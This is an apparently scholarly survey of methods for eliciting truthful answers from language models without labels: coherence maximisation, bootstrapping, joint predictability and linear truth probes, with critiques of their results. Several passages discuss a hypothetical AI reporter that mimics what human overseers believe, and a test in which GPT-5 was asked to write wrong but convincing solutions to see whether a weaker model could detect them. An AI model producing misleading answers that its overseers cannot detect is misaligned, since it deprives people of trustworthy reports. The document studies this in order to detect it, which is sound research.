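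These results concern the worst case. On eight benchmarks, Takemura and colleagues' program never took much more than half a second, although it stopped after finding 10,000 solutions. When different concepts had to get different readings, two benchmarks had no shortcuts, two had one, and two others had 3,455 and 5,759. The two driving benchmarks reached the limit of 10,000. For the four benchmarks without digits, the program used only two to eight artificial training examples, so the full training data might leave fewer shortcuts.

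### Symmetries of the rules

Many shortcuts exist because the rules treat certain values alike. A symmetry of a set of rules is a relabelling of the values that turns every solution into a solution. The symmetries form a group, because applying one after another gives a symmetry, and so does reversing one. In the example with eight readings, swapping 1 and 2 throughout is a symmetry because it leaves the sum 1 + 2 = 3 correct. That example has eight symmetries, including the one that changes nothing, and applying them to the correct reading produces all eight solutions.

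If swapping two values turns any solution into another, the rules can't determine the answer. Takemura and colleagues show that the rules can also fail to determine it when no such swap exists. In their counterexample, a network assigns each of three images a value of 0, 1 or 2, and each value has to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but moving every value up by one, with 2 becoming 0, gives another solution.

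Their definition of a symmetry applies the same relabelling to every concept. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (August 2026), Xu pointed out that this doesn't fit benchmarks with several kinds of concept. One such benchmark shows two objects that must have the same colour, shape and material. With two colours, three shapes and two materials, there are 12 solutions. A single relabelling makes sense only if someone first numbers the values, so that "colour 1" and "shape 1" count as the same value. With that numbering, symmetries connected only 6 of the 66 pairs of solutions. When Xu allowed a separate relabelling for each concept, they connected every pair.

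The first method also gave unstable results, because which shapes seemed interchangeable depended on the order in which a configuration file listed them. The correction concerns how many of the shortcuts are the same mistake under different names. Xu doesn't dispute the published numbers of shortcuts.

Relabelling each digit separately also explains the three readings of the digits from 0 to 4. No single relabelling can turn the correct reading into either shortcut, because both shortcuts give two digits the same value. But the reading of a 2 can cycle through 2, 3 and 4 while the reading of a 3 cycles through 3, 2 and 1, and the reading of a 4 cycles through 4, 3 and 2. Each step turns one solution into the next.

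When every concept is either true or false, the only possible relabelling is to flip some of them. Xu proves that flips account for all the alternatives exactly when the solutions form an affine coset, which means that applying each of a certain set of flips to any one solution produces all the solutions and nothing else. For example, if two bits must differ, the solutions are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and flipping both bits turns each into the other.

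The rule "there is a pedestrian or a red light" has three solutions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No flip preserves this list, because each one turns a solution into (0, 0), which breaks the rule. Flipping the first value does this to (1, 0), flipping the second does it to (0, 1), and flipping both does it to (1, 1). The four railway worlds also lack this kind of symmetry, yet they all have the same loss. A lack of symmetry is therefore no evidence that the rules determine the truth.

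The full driving rules are an extreme case. They use 20 true-or-false concepts, which can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and 812,250 of these combinations lead to the decision to stop and not turn. A training label with that decision therefore excludes less than a quarter of the combinations. The only flip that preserves the list of 812,250 changes a concept that doesn't affect the decision, so symmetries leave 99.9999% of the pairs on the list unconnected.

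Training may not reach most of the solutions that the rules allow. Xu trained networks to read digits using only the results of calculations such as sums and products. In all 94 cases where a network misread the digits but still got the right result, that result was a product of zero. If one of the digits is 0, the other can be anything. Xu's theory also could not rule out misreadings for twelve other results, but none occurred. When Xu changed the multiplication rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the errors moved to 7. The rules can still help predict where shortcuts will occur.

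### Worlds that someone believes

Rules of logic are least useful for catching errors that belong to a consistent story. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the second, and a consistency check might flag the contradiction. An editor could fix it by changing one word, but the story would still be fiction. A language model learns from novels as well as newspapers, and answers that are true only in a story can satisfy as many rules as answers that are true in the real world.

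The beliefs of a model's evaluators are a more practical concern. Burns and colleagues worried about errors that human raters can't detect. A 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, considers how such errors could survive training. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), this approach assumes that an AI system is knowledgeable but that people can't trust its behaviour. The aim is to find patterns in its activations that point to the truth even when its output is misleading.

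The 2021 report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. To find out what has happened, people train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal state. They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer.

The intended reporter would translate what the system has computed and answer that the diamond is gone. But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers that the diamond is still there. The two reporters agree whenever the person's beliefs are correct, so training on those cases can't distinguish them.

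Asking more questions and checking the answers for consistency doesn't help much. Suppose the human simulator is asked whether the diamond is in the vault, whether anyone has taken it, and whether the camera shows the vault as it is. It answers yes, no and yes, as an honest person who had seen only the video would. These answers are false but consistent with each other, so a reward for coherence and confidence gives them the highest possible score.

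People contradict themselves, so a long enough list of questions might reveal inconsistencies in a human simulator's answers. Removing those inconsistencies wouldn't necessarily remove the false belief about the diamond. If that belief conflicts with a true one, dropping either one resolves the conflict. As long as it is logically possible for the diamond to be in the vault, at least one consistent set of answers includes the false belief.

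Experiments suggest that unsupervised methods can pick out answers based on a point of view instead of the true ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. The prompt asked the model to classify the statements by accuracy or by leaning, but most of the methods tested classified them by leaning in both cases.

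These methods used few logical rules, if any, so the experiment doesn't show how much a richer set would have helped. But a party's supporters can hold its positions without contradicting themselves, so answers that follow those positions could pass any test of consistency.

### Rules that contain the answers

A rule that seems purely logical can also contain correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for answers that are logically consistent and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. One test uses TruthfulQA, where each question comes with several proposed answers and the method has to mark each one true or false. The paper's consistency rule for this test is "two different answers cannot both be true".

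In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the test had used a different rule, built from the correct labels. The method had to mark two answers to a question alike if their correct labels were the same, and differently if they were opposite.

Their example is the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" Four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four have the same correct label. The number of ways to mark them depends on the rule:

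| Rule for the four answers | Ways to mark them |
|---|---|
| No rule | 16 |
| At most one is true | 5 |
| All four have the same truth value | 2 |
| Both rules together | 1 |

The published rule leaves five possibilities, so the model still needs some knowledge of geography to choose among them. The rule built from the labels leaves only two, which are that all four answers are true or all four are false. They can't all be true, because four different cities can't all be the biggest. Anyone who knows how the answers were grouped can therefore mark all four as false without knowing anything about Europe.

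Shrivastava and colleagues describe two ways this could have raised the method's score. A model may have learned that London hosts the British government but give no clear answer about Saint Petersburg. Once it rejects London, the rule makes it reject the other three too. The contradiction could also guide the search. If the search marks all four answers as true, the examples in the prompt clearly conflict, which can make the marks harder for the model to predict. The search would then tend to mark them all as false.

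On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues' method matched training on correct labels, but this is weak evidence that a model can find the truth without labels. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same grouping to make their results comparable, so their tests don't measure how much the grouping helped. The published rule would have had a different problem, since it excludes the true world when two differently worded answers are both correct.

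Wen and colleagues' method also did as well as training on correct labels on school mathematics problems, where this leak doesn't arise. If two solutions to the same problem end in different numbers, at most one of them is right. A designer can apply that rule by comparing the final numbers, without knowing which is correct, whereas forming the groups on TruthfulQA required the answer key.

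## Letting a pretrained model's prior choose

Many different sets of answers satisfy the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be right. Wen and colleagues choose among these sets using a pretrained model's prior, the probability it gives to answers after learning to predict text but before anyone trains it for the task. Their method looks for the set that is most predictable as a whole under this prior.

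Using the model's prior breaks the tie between worlds. Suppose the prior gives the four railway worlds their earlier weights of 0.38 (both true), 0.32 (only B), 0.22 (only A) and 0.08 (neither), and the designer adds a penalty of −log₂ of the world's probability to the loss. The penalties are 1.40, 1.64, 2.18 and 3.64 bits, so "both true" now has the lowest total. The power rule also selects "both true", because it has the highest prior probability.

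The joint predictability of a set of answers is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to the whole set. Some papers call this coherence, but unlike de Finetti's coherence condition, it ranks possible worlds instead of treating them all alike.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen and colleagues call their method internal coherence maximisation. It labels each item on a list true or false, using a score called mutual predictability. To compute the score, they hide one label, show the model all the other items with their labels, and record the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. They do this for every item and add up the results:

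M = Σ log P(label of item i, given item i and all the other labelled items).

The full score also subtracts the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other:

U = αM − (number of contradictory pairs).

The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many changes.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a program's tests, along with the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse must have opposite labels, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them favour honest behaviour in one case and dishonest behaviour in the other, so their labels are hard to predict from each other. The other two favour honest behaviour both times or dishonest behaviour both times. The model gives the honest one a higher score because it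 has learned how people use the word "harmless". The wording of the task supplies the bit that contrast-consistent search had to take from the test labels.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to eight items and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items that are logically related to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
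3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable, given all the other labels.
4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two items and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.

The search sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a set of labels that no single change would improve. With α = 50, a change that lowers M by 0.1 lowers U by 5. The search accepts such a change with 61% probability on the first step and about 2% after 1,000 steps. It resolves contradictions before calculating the new score, so a correct label can replace the wrong ones it conflicts with.

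The search's results depend on how many labels it starts with. The model fails to identify the task and performs near chance if there are none, while the search often gets stuck in a poor solution if every item starts with a random label.

### Results and known failures

The researchers either trained the model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt as examples. They tested Llama 3.1 models on four tasks: judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

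| Task | Model size | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training or prompting with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 70 billion | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 70 billion | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | 70 billion | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

For Alpaca, the labels in the last column came from one human rater per item, while the test used the majority view of four, so those labels are a fairly noisy baseline to beat. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time, so the method recovered an ability that the model would have learned poorly from human labels. The TruthfulQA result is less informative because the consistency rule leaked some of the correct labels.

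Wen and colleagues also replaced their labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, and performance fell. They suspect their own labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. That fit is a strength, but it is also a reason for caution, since a model can learn a consistent mistake more easily than a random one.

The method also works for training chatbots. In an early version of *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained this way did better than one trained with human supervision. For the later version, they used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.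 The reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average than the one trained on the method's labels.

The method can't find a concept that isn't salient to the model. To show this, the researchers created pairs of poems and defined the better one as the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. More searching could not have helped, because nothing in the model's prior connects good poetry with mentioning the sun.

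Mutual predictability is also high when every item is labeled "true", because each label is then easy to predict from the others. Without the consistency rule, the search almost always ended with this trivial labeling on Alpaca, but rarely did on TruthfulQA. The rule excludes it on Alpaca because two responses can't each be better than the other. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method's performance comes mostly from mutual predictability and that the consistency rule mainly prevents trivial labelings.

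Starting with all eight labels wrong did less damage. Accuracy on TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama model fell only moderately, since later steps corrected many of the errors. The prior therefore seems to influence the result more than the random starting labels do, at least on a task where the model clearly distinguishes true answers from false ones.

### What simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to find out which parts of the method produce its results. On the same four datasets, they tested procedures that use less compute and don't calculate mutual predictability.

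The simplest approach was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, one of these examples brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Four of them raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, compared with no examples. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of task it faces.

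Another procedure, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones, and bootstrapping took two rounds to make much progress toward the higher figure. On TruthfulQA, every round brought the model closer to its accuracy with correct examples.

The researchers also corrected contradictions directly. When answers to a mathematics problem conflicted, they marked at most one as true, the one the model was most confident in. Training on the model's first guesses after this correction nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. On the blog posts, bootstrapping worked as well as correct examples when combined with either this correction or a preference for confident answers.

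These results make the original ones less surprising, because on such datasets the model is already close to the right answers and needs little help to give them. The experiments show that the compute-heavy search for mutual predictability is often unnecessary. They don't show that mutual predictability is irrelevant, since bootstrapping may raise it indirectly.

Shrivastava and colleagues also trained on GSM8K and Alpaca, which have over ten times more examples than Wen and colleagues used. Training on all the correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points. Most of the less compute-intensive label-free methods gained nothing from the extra examples, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, but accuracy was no better than with the small training sets. Shrivastava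 and colleagues did not test internal coherence maximisation at this scale.

They also had trouble reproducing the original method. They used the official code, with settings that its authors confirmed, but the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to locate it. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

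A member of the original team did, however, replicate the findings with different code on another model. Mahbub, Pei and Feng later obtained good results with most of the six models they tried in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), although Feng had also worked on the original paper. The method can clearly work, but it is uncertain how reliably it works for researchers outside the original team.

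The amount of computation is a further obstacle. The model must predict every label again at each step, so labelling 256 items takes at least 33,000 predictions, and labelling 1,000 takes about half a million. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, labelling 256 items took hours on four powerful graphics processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

The original prompts ended with a space, which may have exaggerated the method's advantage over asking the model directly. Llama models tend to produce a number after a trailing space. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance from Spain instead of "Paris". Removing the space slightly improved accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, and helped more when the prompt contained randomly labelled examples.

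### Predictability as description length

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work. To calculate joint predictability, they have the model give a probability to the first answer, then to each later answer given all the earlier ones. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole set. The order of the answers makes no difference if the model follows the rules of probability exactly, but real language models do so only approximately.

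The negative base-2 logarithm of this product is the number of bits needed to write down all the answers in an efficient code, so the most predictable set of answers has the shortest description. Answers that follow a pattern take fewer bits to describe than unrelated ones.

Their example concerns the sauces people choose for burgers and fries:

| | Mayonnaise on burger | Mustard on burger | Other on burger |
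|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise is less popular than mustard on burgers and less popular than ketchup on fries, with a probability of 0.30 against 0.35 in each case. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair. It takes 1.74 bits to describe, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries takes 2.51. Someone who chose the most popular sauce for each food separately would miss the most probable pair.

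Qiu and colleagues search for predictable sets with Gibbs sampling, a standard procedure. It repeatedly picks one question and samples a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. In the long run, it samples whole sets of answers from a power distribution, but this can take a very long time. In the sauce example, a search that starts with mustard and ketchup can never reach mayonnaise, because it would have to pass through a pair with mayonnaise on only one of the two, and those pairs have zero probability.

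They prove that bootstrapping approximates sampling from the same distribution when the power is close to 1. Bootstrapping's success in the experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues therefore fits the theory, but it also suggests that the original search may be unnecessary.

The theory's accuracy guarantee requires some correct labels. Suppose a designer has labels for N questions drawn at random from a long list, and let ℓ be the number of bits needed to describe a set of answers to the whole list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of every set on the whole list is within

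r = √[(2ℓ + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

of its accuracy on the labelled questions. Sets with short descriptions have a smaller r, so their accuracy on the labels is a better guide to their accuracy elsewhere. The designer chooses the set with the highest value of labelled accuracy minus r.

The chosen set's accuracy on the whole list is guaranteed to be at least 1 − r*, where r* is the r of the true answers. The true answers get every label right, so their value is 1 − r*. The chosen set's value is at least as high, and its accuracy can't be lower than its value. Qiu and colleagues state a weaker bound, 1 − 2r*.

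Suppose the list has 10,000 questions and the true answers take only 100 bits to describe, so the model gives each true answer a probability of about 99.3% on average, given the ones before it. With δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees that the chosen set is at least 68% accurate if there are 1,000 labels, but it guarantees nothing if there are only 100, even though the model gives each true answer such a high probability.

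Internal coherence maximisation uses no labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising joint predictability alone has the same effect, if the model has already learned from enough labelled examples of the right kind and the number of new questions is suitable. They give a heuristic argument for this but say they haven't proved it.

They prove that a version of the guarantee is strongest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that produced the data, which is why they use a pretrained model. They warn that the theorem concerns only a worst-case lower bound, so a method with the best guarantee may still do worse than others on ordinary problems. They haven't compared their method with other ways of preventing overfitting.

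That theorem is further limited because it counts a set of answers as accurate if it agrees with answers drawn from the distribution that produced the data. If people produced the data, repeating a common mistake improves accuracy in this sense.

### Experiments with joint predictability

Qiu and colleagues tested their approach on GSM8K with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 40 rounds, the model re-answered some of 100 questions, using its current answers to the others as examples. For about half of the new answers, the examples came from its initial answers instead, because using only current answers sometimes made the process collapse. Across 100 repetitions, accuracy on 200 separate test questions rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, depending on how many answers the model kept in each round.

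The improvement is real, but the model's developer reports 44.4% accuracy on GSM8K. The two figures come from different prompts and scoring methods, so they aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that the procedure mostly recovered an ability that a better prompt could also have brought out.

Another experiment compared three kinds of prior from the Qwen3 family: pretrained models, models trained further as chatbots, and models trained to reason. The researchers measured how well each prior predicted text written by eight other models, then compared the results with the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. As the priors grew larger, the match with the ratings improved most for pretrained models and least for chatbots.

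Qiu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that pretrained priors track truthfulness best and that training on human preferences makes them track it less well. But LMArena ratings measure which responses people prefer, and people can prefer a persuasive answer that is wrong. With only eight models to rate, the experiment is weak evidence about truthfulness.

The deception experiment bears more directly on truth. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to groups of about five related applied mathematics problems and solutions that the researchers had asked it to make wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored them. When it scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probability. But the honest solutions gained more probability when the model saw the solutions in a group together.

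Qiu and colleagues explain that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with other work on the same topic. This is plausible, and it is encouraging that such a weak model could detect the difference. But the successful measure subtracts the separate solutions' probabilities from the probability of the group, so it differs from the joint predictability that the methods maximise. GPT-5 also had no reason to make its false solutions support each other. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal might not detect deception that arises naturally or is trained to escape detection.

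Maximising joint predictability for too long can make answers to unrelated questions converge in style. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, even though only a quarter of the questions were emotional. The model eventually described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The researchers chose the setup that showed the effect most clearly, and the experiment measured style rather than correctness.

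### Can a false set of answers win?

Critics object that these methods will settle on any set of answers that fits together well, including a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that the vast amount of text a pretrained model has learned from acts as a form of supervision, and that most false sets of answers conflict with that text and so have low joint predictability. They add that models with stronger reasoning will detect more of these conflicts. They leave open whether this is enough to determine a unique answer.

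The reply is right that a prior rules out a lot. A loss based only on logic gives "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" the same score, but any good language model prefers the first. The dispute is about false beliefs that many people hold and write about consistently.

Mahbub and colleagues show that one prior can contain several such sets. They applied internal coherence maximisation to opinion surveys, naming a country or a political group in the prompt, and used the resulting labels as examples for new questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama then predicted the majority answer of American political groups 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when the examples had correct labels. For countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%. The method produced no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American independents.

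Most of these questions concern values, so the different answers needn't be errors. But the same model and method produced the views of Democrats or Republicans depending on the name in the prompt. If two groups disagree about a fact, at least one of the sets of views that the method can recover includes a false belief.

A simple calculation shows how a false set can win even when the model usually prefers the truth. Suppose that 90% of the text about some subject comes from informed writers, who answer each yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.9 and make their mistakes independently. The other 10% comes from followers of a doctrine that is wrong about every question, and they give its answer with probability 0.99. A model that has learned this mixture perfectly gives these probabilities to the two sets:

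| Number of questions | All true answers | All the doctrine's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 10 | 0.314 | 0.090 |
| 24 | 0.072 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.037 |

On any single question, the model gives the true answer more than four times the probability of the doctrine's answer. With 24 or more questions, however, the doctrine's answers are the most predictable set. The rarity of the doctrine's followers lowers the set's probability relative to the truth by a factor of nine only once, while their close agreement with each other raises it by about 10% with every question. As in the sauce example, each answer in the winning set is less popular on its own.

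Mutual predictability, the score that Wen and colleagues use, favors the doctrine's labels over the true ones once there are at least three questions. Two visible doctrine labels make it likely that the writer is a follower, so the model gives the third doctrine label a probability of 0.915, compared with 0.900 for a third true label after two true ones. The rarity of followers hardly affects the score, because the visible labels already point to a follower.

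Qiu and colleagues propose that, to avoid this kind of failure, the true answers must have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the prior. The example easily meets this condition, since with 24 questions the true set takes 3.8 bits and the average draw takes about 10.8. But the method selects the shortest description, and the doctrine takes only 3.7 bits, so meeting the condition doesn't prevent the failure.

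The result would be different if the false beliefs varied from person to person while informed writers agreed. The true set would then be the easiest to predict, and choosing the most predictable set would remove scattered errors more easily than shared ones. This is probably why the methods do well at school mathematics, where there are many ways to get a sum wrong.

Results on some popular misconceptions support the reply. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested language models on myths such as the claims that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained and that lie detectors accurately detect dishonesty. As the title indicates, the models were less inclined than people to believe the myths. The internet contains both the myths and psychologists' refutations of them, and the models could learn from the refutations.

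A misconception that nobody has refuted is a harder test. Until the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A model trained only on medical texts from before then would have given high probability to the claims that stress causes ulcers, that reducing acid is the right treatment and that antibiotics are useless. These claims fit together, and the prior would have ranked them above the true ones. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren overturned them by finding a bacterium in patients' stomachs, which no analysis of the older texts could have revealed.

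Qiu and colleagues themselves note that people have usually exposed mistaken ideologies by checking them against new observations. That supports the objection as much as the reply, because new observations add information that the prior didn't contain. Without them, a developer would see only confident answers that agree with each other. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method's failure can stay hidden in this way until it causes serious harm.

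## Assuming that truth is a direction in the model

Contrast-consistent search looks for a single direction in a model's activations (a weighted sum of them) that separates true texts from false ones. Expecting it to work on new questions means assuming that such a direction exists and works for more than one topic, which is the truth-direction hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, we can rule out any false set of beliefs that no single direction could produce.

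### The assumption in exact terms

At each layer, the open model Llama-3.1-8B represents the last token of a text with 4,096 numbers. Every statement s therefore becomes a point h(s) in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The hypothesis holds for a set of topics if there are a direction v and a threshold b such that, for every statement on every one of those topics,

v · h(s) > b if s is true, and v · h(s) < b if s is false.

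Statements about cities, sums and medicines must all share the same v. In practice, researchers tolerate some exceptions.

Applying the hypothesis requires finding the line along which v lies and knowing which end of it is the "true" end. Choosing the end takes one bit of information, as in contrast-consistent search, but one bit is enough only if the same line works for every topic. If ten topics have ten separate lines, there are 1,024 ways to choose the ends.

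### What linearity excludes

In 1965, Thomas Cover published a theorem that counts the labellings a linear probe can produce. Cover and Efron trace an equivalent theorem to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826. Suppose N points lie in d dimensions in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of ways to divide them into "true" and "false" with a flat boundary through the origin is

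C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)],

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. A threshold other than zero has the same effect as one extra dimension, so it hardly changes the count.

Orhan (2014) proves the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if its boundary can pass through the new point, since tilting the boundary slightly then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula follows because a single point has two labellings.

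For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. Here are the counts for larger cases:

| Dimensions | Statements | All labellings | Linear labellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 2^1,000 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 2^8,192 | 2^8,191 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 2^100,000 | about 2^24,700 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2^1,000 | about 2^462 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2^100,000 | about 2^1,127 |

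With 1,000 statements in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can produce every possible labelling, so assuming that truth is linear rules out none of them. A probe that perfectly separates 1,000 true and false training statements is therefore no evidence of a truth direction, because another probe could separate the same statements just as perfectly if coin tosses had labelled them. With 8,192 statements, the assumption rules out exactly half of the labellings, which provides one bit of information. With 100,000, it provides about 75,300 of the 100,000 bits needed to identify the true labelling, leaving about 2^24,700 possible labellings.

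The last two rows show how much a lower dimension would help. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the activations they studied in Llama-3.3-70B had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The activations still vary a little in the other dimensions, so the smaller counts apply only to probes that ignore this variation.

A designer could also require a margin, with every statement at least a distance γ from the boundary. If no activation is longer than R, then at most R²/γ² statements can receive every possible labelling, whatever the dimension. To see why, take n statements, add the activations of those labelled true and subtract the rest. Averaged over all labellings, the squared length of the result is at most nR², so for some labelling the length is at most R√n. A probe that produces this labelling with the required margin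 must give the result a score of at least nγ. The score can't exceed the length, so nγ ≤ R√n, which gives n ≤ R²/γ². For a margin of one-tenth of R, the limit is 100 statements. But requiring a margin favours any salient feature, and the sentiment of a film review may have a wider margin than truth.

Requiring the same direction to work across topics would exclude far more labelings. Once someone has fixed the direction, the threshold and the "true" end on one topic, these determine every label on a second topic. Experiments can test transfer by checking those labels. Even if the labels are correct, the feature that transferred might be how widely people believe a statement, rather than whether it is true.

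### Evidence for a shared direction

The best-known early evidence comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models on simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate at judging whether translations of Spanish words were correct. This transfer was impressive because the two subjects have little in common on the surface.

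The probes might instead detect probable text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark used negated statements, where probable text is often false. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets, so the truth probes must have relied on something else.

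Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing the activations would change the model's verdicts. Their direction ran from the average activation for false statements about cities to the average for true ones. Adding it to the activations for false translations in the 13-billion-parameter model closed 85% of the gap between its verdicts on false and true statements. Subtracting it from the activations for true translations closed 97% of the gap the other way. However, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text closed 70% and 54% of these gaps, even though probes trained on that text were poor at telling true statements from false ones. A direction can therefore influence a model's verdicts without representing truth.

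Later studies mostly report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A probe that separates true from false statements perfectly but scores the false ones higher gets 0.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in six topics. The probes did better than chance in none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, in four with Llama-3.1-8B, and in all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, but the trend supports Marks and Tegmark's view that larger models have a more general representation of truth. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to exam and trivia questions.

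As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, and the probe's AUROC on new statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The statements had to be new because, by Cover's theorem, a probe in so many dimensions can fit a modest number of training labels even when the network has learned nothing. This drop is good evidence that the direction came from the model's training.

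In a more practical test, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all answers, and 64.1% of the accepted ones were correct. It therefore kept 93% of the correct answers but also nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of statements on Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of the five transferred well to the others.

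### Where transfer fails

Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". Someone who used the first kind of statement to choose the "true" end would swap the true and false labels on the second kind. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds shared a direction.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the same reversal within a single model. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on other tasks. These are some of their results:

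| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| City facts, layers 4–10 | Negated city facts | about 0 |
| One-step arithmetic, layer 25 | City facts, including negations and conjunctions | 0.96 |
| Counting over two cities, layer 25 | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Two-step arithmetic, layer 25 | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |

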